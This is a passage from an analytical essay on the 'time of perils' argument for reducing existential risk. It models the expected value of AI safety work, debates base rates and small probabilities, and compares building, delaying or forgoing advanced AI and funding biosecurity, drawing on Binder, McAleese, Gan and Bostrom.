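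Mathers's third point is the strongest. Thorstad is right that most detailed stories about the future must be very improbable, but this applies much less to an outcome that many people would try to bring about and could reach by several routes. Mathers's point still doesn't establish that they would succeed, since almost everyone has wanted peace for a long time and wars still happen.

The same institutions that could make safety last could also keep a cruel regime in power for just as long, which is a more worrying counterpart than the carols. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a stable good future and a 2 percent chance of a stable future that is as bad as the other is good. Preventing an AI catastrophe makes both possible, so the cut in AI risk is worth about 7.5*v* instead of 9.4*v*. If the two futures were equally likely, they would cancel out, which is the exception Chappell allows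 for.

Thorstad also warns against repeating the gambit. If the best work on existential risk starts out many orders of magnitude better than its rivals, it can lose some of them and still be better. But its defenders tend to give this same answer to doubts about the time of perils, huge future populations and moral theory, and each time they concede more orders of magnitude. A 1 percent credence in lasting safety reduces the table's 9,260*v* to 93*v*, and another independent doubt of the same size reduces it to about 1*v*. Bentham's Bulldog starts with a much larger value, but only by assuming populations that need separate support. The discount should be smaller for doubts that tend to be right or wrong together, for the same reason that one shouldn't multiply Bernard's premises as if they were independent.

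### Starting from what has already happened

One attempt to find a reasonable starting probability came from Linchuan Zhang, who argued under Thorstad's 2022 forum post that the time of perils looks surprising only if one ignores the alternatives. Zhang listed four:

- Risk is low now, and the evidence that it is high is wrong.
- Risk has always been high and always will be.
- Risk used to be low, has recently become high, and will stay high until humanity dies out.
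- Risk used to be low, has recently become high, and will become low again.

Thorstad's paper grants that risk is high now, which rules out the possibility that it is low. The possibility that risk has always been this high is almost impossible to reconcile with human survival. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and at a 20 percent risk per century their chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in 10²⁹⁰. The remaining possibilities are permanent danger and temporary danger, the time of perils. Zhang saw no reason to think permanent danger much more likely, and wouldn't put the probability of a time of perils below 10 percent without positive arguments against it.

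Another commenter replied that the fourth possibility includes many futures that don't help the argument, such as a long dangerous period or a modest fall in risk. Thorstad's argument only requires that a short dangerous period followed by very low risk be unlikely. The commenter added that risk might instead keep rising, oscillate or wander at random, and that the danger lasts on many of these paths. The commenter didn't put much weight on this exercise, however, because technology drives the risk and nobody can forecast the risk without thinking carefully about technology.

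Zhang largely accepted this and admitted overlooking the possibility of oscillation. But Zhang thought such general considerations could justify only about 90 to 99.9 percent confidence against the time of perils, not the much higher confidence needed to make its probability negligible. That leaves a probability of 0.1 to 10 percent. With a post-peril risk of 0.01 percent, the cut in AI risk would be worth between 0.2*v* and 9.4*v*, so the remaining disagreement covers nearly the whole range from a very weak case to a fairly strong one.

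Zhang also compared humanity with a person whose risk of death suddenly jumps. Someone who dodges a bullet or recovers from an infection usually returns to about the risk they had before. Zhang could think of hardly anyone who repeatedly faces a one in five chance of death for a long time, or who comes out of danger much safer than they were before it. This gives some support to a return to the old level, which for humanity is roughly Ord's 0.01 percent per century from natural causes, but none to a fall a hundred times lower, to one in a million, which produces the very large values in the table. The comparison is also limited because humanity, unlike a person recovering from an illness, can keep inventing new dangers.

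### Where effort and a vast future coincide

A friend of Zhang's pointed out that averaging over possible worlds makes it easy to overestimate the value of work on AI risk. This work is astronomically valuable only in worlds where the danger is real but temporary. In some other worlds danger is permanent, and preventing one catastrophe only postpones the next. In others humanity was never in danger, and it has a vast future whatever anyone does. The error is to combine the amount of risk in the permanently dangerous worlds with the size of the future in the safe ones.

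| Kind of world | Probability | AI risk this century | Total risk per century afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently dangerous | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Never in danger | 50% | 0 | 0.01% |
| Dangerous for now | 5% | 20% | 0.01% |

In this example, cutting AI risk by a tenth is worth about 10*v*. Ignoring other risks this century, multiplying the average AI risk of 10 percent by the 55 percent chance that later risk will be very low gives a value of about 55*v*. This is too high because half of the probability is on worlds with no AI risk to cut, and those worlds account for most of the chance of a long future.

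Evidence that alignment is easy makes a good future more likely, but it may do so by making it more likely that alignment would succeed without further work. Someone who becomes more hopeful for that reason shouldn't conclude that alignment work has become more valuable. In the AI-only argument, the value of that work rises with evidence that success depends on it and that safety would follow.

The work also has to secure the long future, not merely delay its loss. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* gives the extreme case of an intervention that removes all extinction risk for ten years but postpones extinction by only one second. With ten billion people alive, that adds 317 years of human life in total. Chappell answers this kind of objection by saying that the high expected values come from other possibilities, which offer far longer extensions. That is true, but one still has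 to estimate how likely present work is to bring them about.

### Very small probabilities

Fanaticism is the view that even the tiniest chance of a good outcome is better than a certain, modest benefit, provided the outcome is good enough. People who reject it often ignore probabilities below some threshold, or give them less weight than an expected value calculation would.

*Epistemics (Part 10)* lists several proposed thresholds below which a probability can be ignored. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, Émile Borel one in a million, and Bradley Monton five in 10¹⁶. It also quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They add that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile cycle ride with a one in a million risk of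 death.

If averting the catastrophe leads to lasting safety only 1 percent of the time, the chance that the billion dollars secures a vast future is one in ten million, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but far above Monton's. It would still be above Monton's if the 1 percent were replaced with the 0.00038 percent that Bernard got by multiplying the probabilities of 18 premises. Reflective Altruism replies that uncertainty about moral theory and decision theory could push the total below even Monton's threshold. But whether a probability is too small to count also depends on how much work one considers at once. On the same assumptions as the first calculation, a worldwide effort that cut AI risk from 10 to 9 percent would have a one in 10,000 chance of securing the vast future, which is above all three thresholds.

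## How the answer bears on building, delaying or forgoing advanced AI

Cutting AI risk by a tenth is worth 100*v* if AI is the only serious existential risk, and 93*v* if there are others that aligned AI would end. The present is critical either way. But whether to build advanced AI at all can depend on whether there are other risks.

### Building AI or never building it

If AI is the only serious risk, never building advanced AI would end the danger as surely as aligning it would. But if there are other serious risks that only aligned AI can end, forgoing AI leaves humanity exposed to them forever.

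The values below come from extending the model that splits risk by source, and no published paper reports them. The inputs are still a 10 percent risk from building AI, a 7.4 percent risk per century from other sources in cases where those are serious, and a 0.01 percent risk per century once the perils are over.

| Choice | A: AI is the only serious risk | B: only aligned AI would end the other risks | C: nothing would end the other risks |
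|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 10,000*v* | 12.5*v* | 12.5*v* |
| Build this century, at 10% AI risk | 9,000*v* | 8,330*v* | 11.3*v* |
| Build next century, at 5% | 9,500*v* | 8,150*v* | 11.9*v* |
| Build next century, at 2% | 9,800*v* | 8,400*v* | 12.3*v* |

In version A, building AI reduces the expected value of a very long future by a tenth and brings no benefit in return. In version B, building AI is worth more than 600 times as much as never building it, and would still be the better choice if AI risk were 99.8 percent.

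Version A's case against building depends on the assumption that aligned AI would improve nothing except AI risk. Building would be the better choice if aligned AI also made each later century 12 percent better, or cut the remaining 0.01 percent risk by more than a tenth. Both seem plausible for a technology that might cure most diseases and watch for asteroids. Version A is therefore a much stronger argument for waiting a very long time than for never building.

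Economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the risks of a world without AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a benevolent planner who could not eliminate the risk of extinction from AI might prefer to forgo the technology. In the model's preferred version, the planner is so risk-averse that extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing to welfare, so even explosive growth can't make up for a chance of extinction. The model also assumes that there is no existential risk without an AI takeover, which makes it a version A model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to studies in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". They accept that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, but argue that any state risk makes some growth safer than none.

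*The Economics of p(doom)* notes in a footnote that a small background risk would not change its results qualitatively, because the planner discounts the future. At the lowest discount rate it considers, 0.2 percent a year, the future counts for about as much as 500 undiscounted years. A background risk of 7.4 percent per century would shorten that only modestly, to about 360 years. The enormous gap in version B between building and never building therefore appears only for someone who gives distant centuries nearly full weight, as in the astronomical value thesis.

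Version D, in which the other risks end without AI's help, falls between A and B. If those risks would end within two centuries, never building advanced AI is worth more than building it now at 10 percent risk. Building it is worth more if they would otherwise last three centuries or longer and aligned AI would end them this century.

A reader who is unsure which version is right can average their results, weighted by the probability of each. The earlier illustrative odds were a 5 percent chance that AI is the only serious risk there will ever be and, if it is not, a 30 percent chance that aligned AI would end the others. With those odds, building is worth about 2,800*v* and never building about 510*v*. Never building has the higher expected value only if the chance that AI is the sole risk is above 71 percent.

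### How long to wait

Most people who want to slow AI down would still build it eventually. In version B, waiting a century exposes humanity to the 7.4 percent risk one more time before any protection arrives, so the delay is justified only if AI risk falls from 10 percent to below about 2.8 percent. In version A, any fall in AI risk is enough to justify the delay.

In a 2021 forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder argued that humanity should delay launching AGI as long as each year's wait raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than background risk lowers humanity's chance of surviving to launch it. Under this rule, if AI risk falls by a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch once AI risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If some background risk always remains, the rule eventually favors launching, however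 dangerous the system is.

Binder's model also implies that progress in AI safety could make a catastrophe more likely when governments are rivals. A government cares about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. If it thought it had a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, under the same rule it would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent could then lead the government to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

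McAleese applied similar reasoning to Ord's estimates in 2022. He assumed a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if someone built superintelligence that year, and a reduction of about one percentage point for each year of alignment research. The state risks (natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics) total only about 0.003 percent a year, some 300 times less than the yearly reduction from alignment research. On these numbers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

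The other transition risks, such as engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, come to about 8 percent per century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese was less sure whether these risks favor delay. If superintelligence arrives early, humanity might face only AI risk, whereas if it arrives late, humanity might have to survive several other dangerous inventions first and then AI as well. McAleese concluded that delaying is better if the other risks are low or falling, and that hurrying may be better if they are higher than AI risk or rising.

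McAleese's own inputs favour delay more than this suggests. Spread evenly, 8 percent a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of what a year of alignment research is supposed to gain. Fifty years of waiting would add about 4 percent of other risk and remove all 50 percent of the AI risk. The weak part is the steady one-point gain, which McAleese calls a guess. Getting from 2 percent to 1 percent may be much harder than getting from 50 to 49, and once a year of research gains less than the other risks cost, waiting stops paying. (This point would come far sooner with several serious risks than with one.)

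Nearly all current proposals are for much shorter delays, and for those the number of other risks hardly matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an 18-month period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The scenario uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that people have a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control if development runs at full speed. The group thinks strict safety rules could reduce this to about 40 percent, and Gan represents those rules as a 12-month pause at the start of the period.

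Over those 12 months, other risks of 7.4 percent per century would add less than 0.08 percentage points. Even if the pause achieved only a hundredth of the 35-point reduction, it would be worthwhile in both version A and version B. The productivity of safety research matters far more, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured it. The model's value for this productivity is fitted to the 40 percent figure, so it isn't evidence that a year's pause would reduce risk so much. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no rule could guarantee both the scenario's cap on monthly risk (about 5 percent) and a delay of no more than a year.

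### The people alive now

The comparison so far leaves out what people already alive would lose from a delay. Bostrom (2026) considers only these people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

The simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the lifespan they could expect if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

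(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets AI risk fall with time and gets a rule like Binder's, but with ordinary mortality of 2.5 percent a year in place of the background existential risk. Ageing threatens living people as pandemics and war threaten humanity in version B. The comparison below applies both rules to an AI risk that falls by a tenth of its level each year. The last two rows assume that aligned AI would remove the background risk entirely.

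| What waiting exposes people to | Risk per year | AI risk at which to launch | Wait if AI risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | None | 9 years |
| Several serious existential risks | 0.08% | 0.7% | 25 years | 40 years |
| Only the small risks in version A | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 88 years | 103 years |

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for impatience, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and reluctance to gamble with one's life. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study directly, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

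In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores future generations and most of what living people want. Haggstrom thinks that few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion argued that the choice of moral framework determines the answer in advance. Another pointed out that a bad outcome could be worse than death, for example if the powerful used AI to keep everyone else in servitude.

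Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this perspective all things considered, but thinks it may deserve some weight in a more complex view. According to a note on the forum version of the paper, he had also planned to analyse timing from the perspective of existential risk, but set this aside because of length.

The objection about future generations matters most here, because the time of perils argument depends on them. In the same units, 1,360 extra years for each of eight billion people are worth about 11*v*, while building AI in version A at 10 percent risk loses 1,000*v*. Someone who accepts the astronomical value thesis therefore can't use the deaths of living people to justify much haste. Someone who cares mainly about living people has reason to hurry whether or not there are other existential risks.

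### Whether people can hold back

A ban on advanced AI ends the danger only if nobody ever breaks it, and a secret project would probably take fewer precautions than an open one. If a secret project had a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and an open one had a 10 percent chance, then in version A a ban would be safer than building openly only if the ban had more than an 80 percent chance of lasting for good.

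Rivalry makes even short pauses hard to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader that is six months ahead and can pause alone for about 12 months before its rival catches up and overtakes it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can still lead states to hold back if they think the risk is high enough. In one of its four scenarios, both states prefer to pause whatever the other does. In another, both would like a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. A leader may also choose to pause while the state behind it keeps racing.

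According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord is fairly hopeful that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would let people see the danger in existing systems instead of having to extrapolate. But a later agreement would have to cover more groups, because hardware gets cheaper over time. In McAleese's worst case, it would have to cover anyone with a personal computer.

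Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong, including military exemptions, a totalitarian enforcement system, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. A permanent ban would do little harm to survival in version A, but in version B it would lose nearly everything, so even a 1 percent chance of one would be as bad as 13 years of waiting. Supporters of a pause who believe in version B therefore have good reason to want an expiry date or clear conditions for resuming.

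### Dividing effort between AI safety and other risks

In version B, people have to survive every other danger until aligned AI arrives, and then survive AI. A percentage point off either risk is worth about the same, 93*v* for AI and 90*v* for the rest. Donors can then simply ask which work removes more points for the money. The size of the other risks depends on how long the wait is:

| Aligned AI arrives in | Cutting AI risk by a tenth | Cutting the other risks by a tenth until then |
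|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99*v* | 7*v* |
| 50 years | 96*v* | 34*v* |
| 100 years | 93*v* | 67*v* |

Engineered pandemics account for a little under half of the last column on Ord's figures. If aligned AI is ten years away, biosecurity would need to achieve a proportional cut roughly thirty times as large as AI safety's for the same money. It may well do so in some cases, since AI safety already attracts a lot of talent and stockpiling masks is comparatively easy. The last years before aligned AI could also be unusually dangerous. If early AI systems made the other risks ten times as high for that decade, the 7*v* would rise to about 67*v*.

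Biosecurity is worth much less in version A. Cutting all the risks other than AI by a tenth for a century is worth only 0.09*v*, compared with 100*v* for AI risk. Biosecurity is still worth funding, because a pandemic that kills a hundred million people is worth preventing even if humanity would recover. It is also needed to reduce AI risk if that includes pandemics designed with AI.

In version C, protection that lasts only until aligned AI arrives is also worth just 0.09*v*, because the danger is the same afterwards. Effort in that version should go into protection that lasts, such as permanent controls on dangerous biological materials or buildings designed to stop infections spreading.

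The two kinds of work also support each other. McAleese points out that reducing the other risks makes it safer to delay AI if alignment needs more time. If biosecurity and diplomacy halved the other risks, from 7.4 to 3.7 percent per century, a century's delay in version B would be worthwhile once AI risk fell below about 6.5 percent. Without that reduction, AI risk would have to fall below 2.8 percent. Slowing other dangerous technologies along with AI would have a similar effect. Someone who wants a long pause and believes in version B therefore has a strong reason to fund biosecurity, even if AI worries them most.
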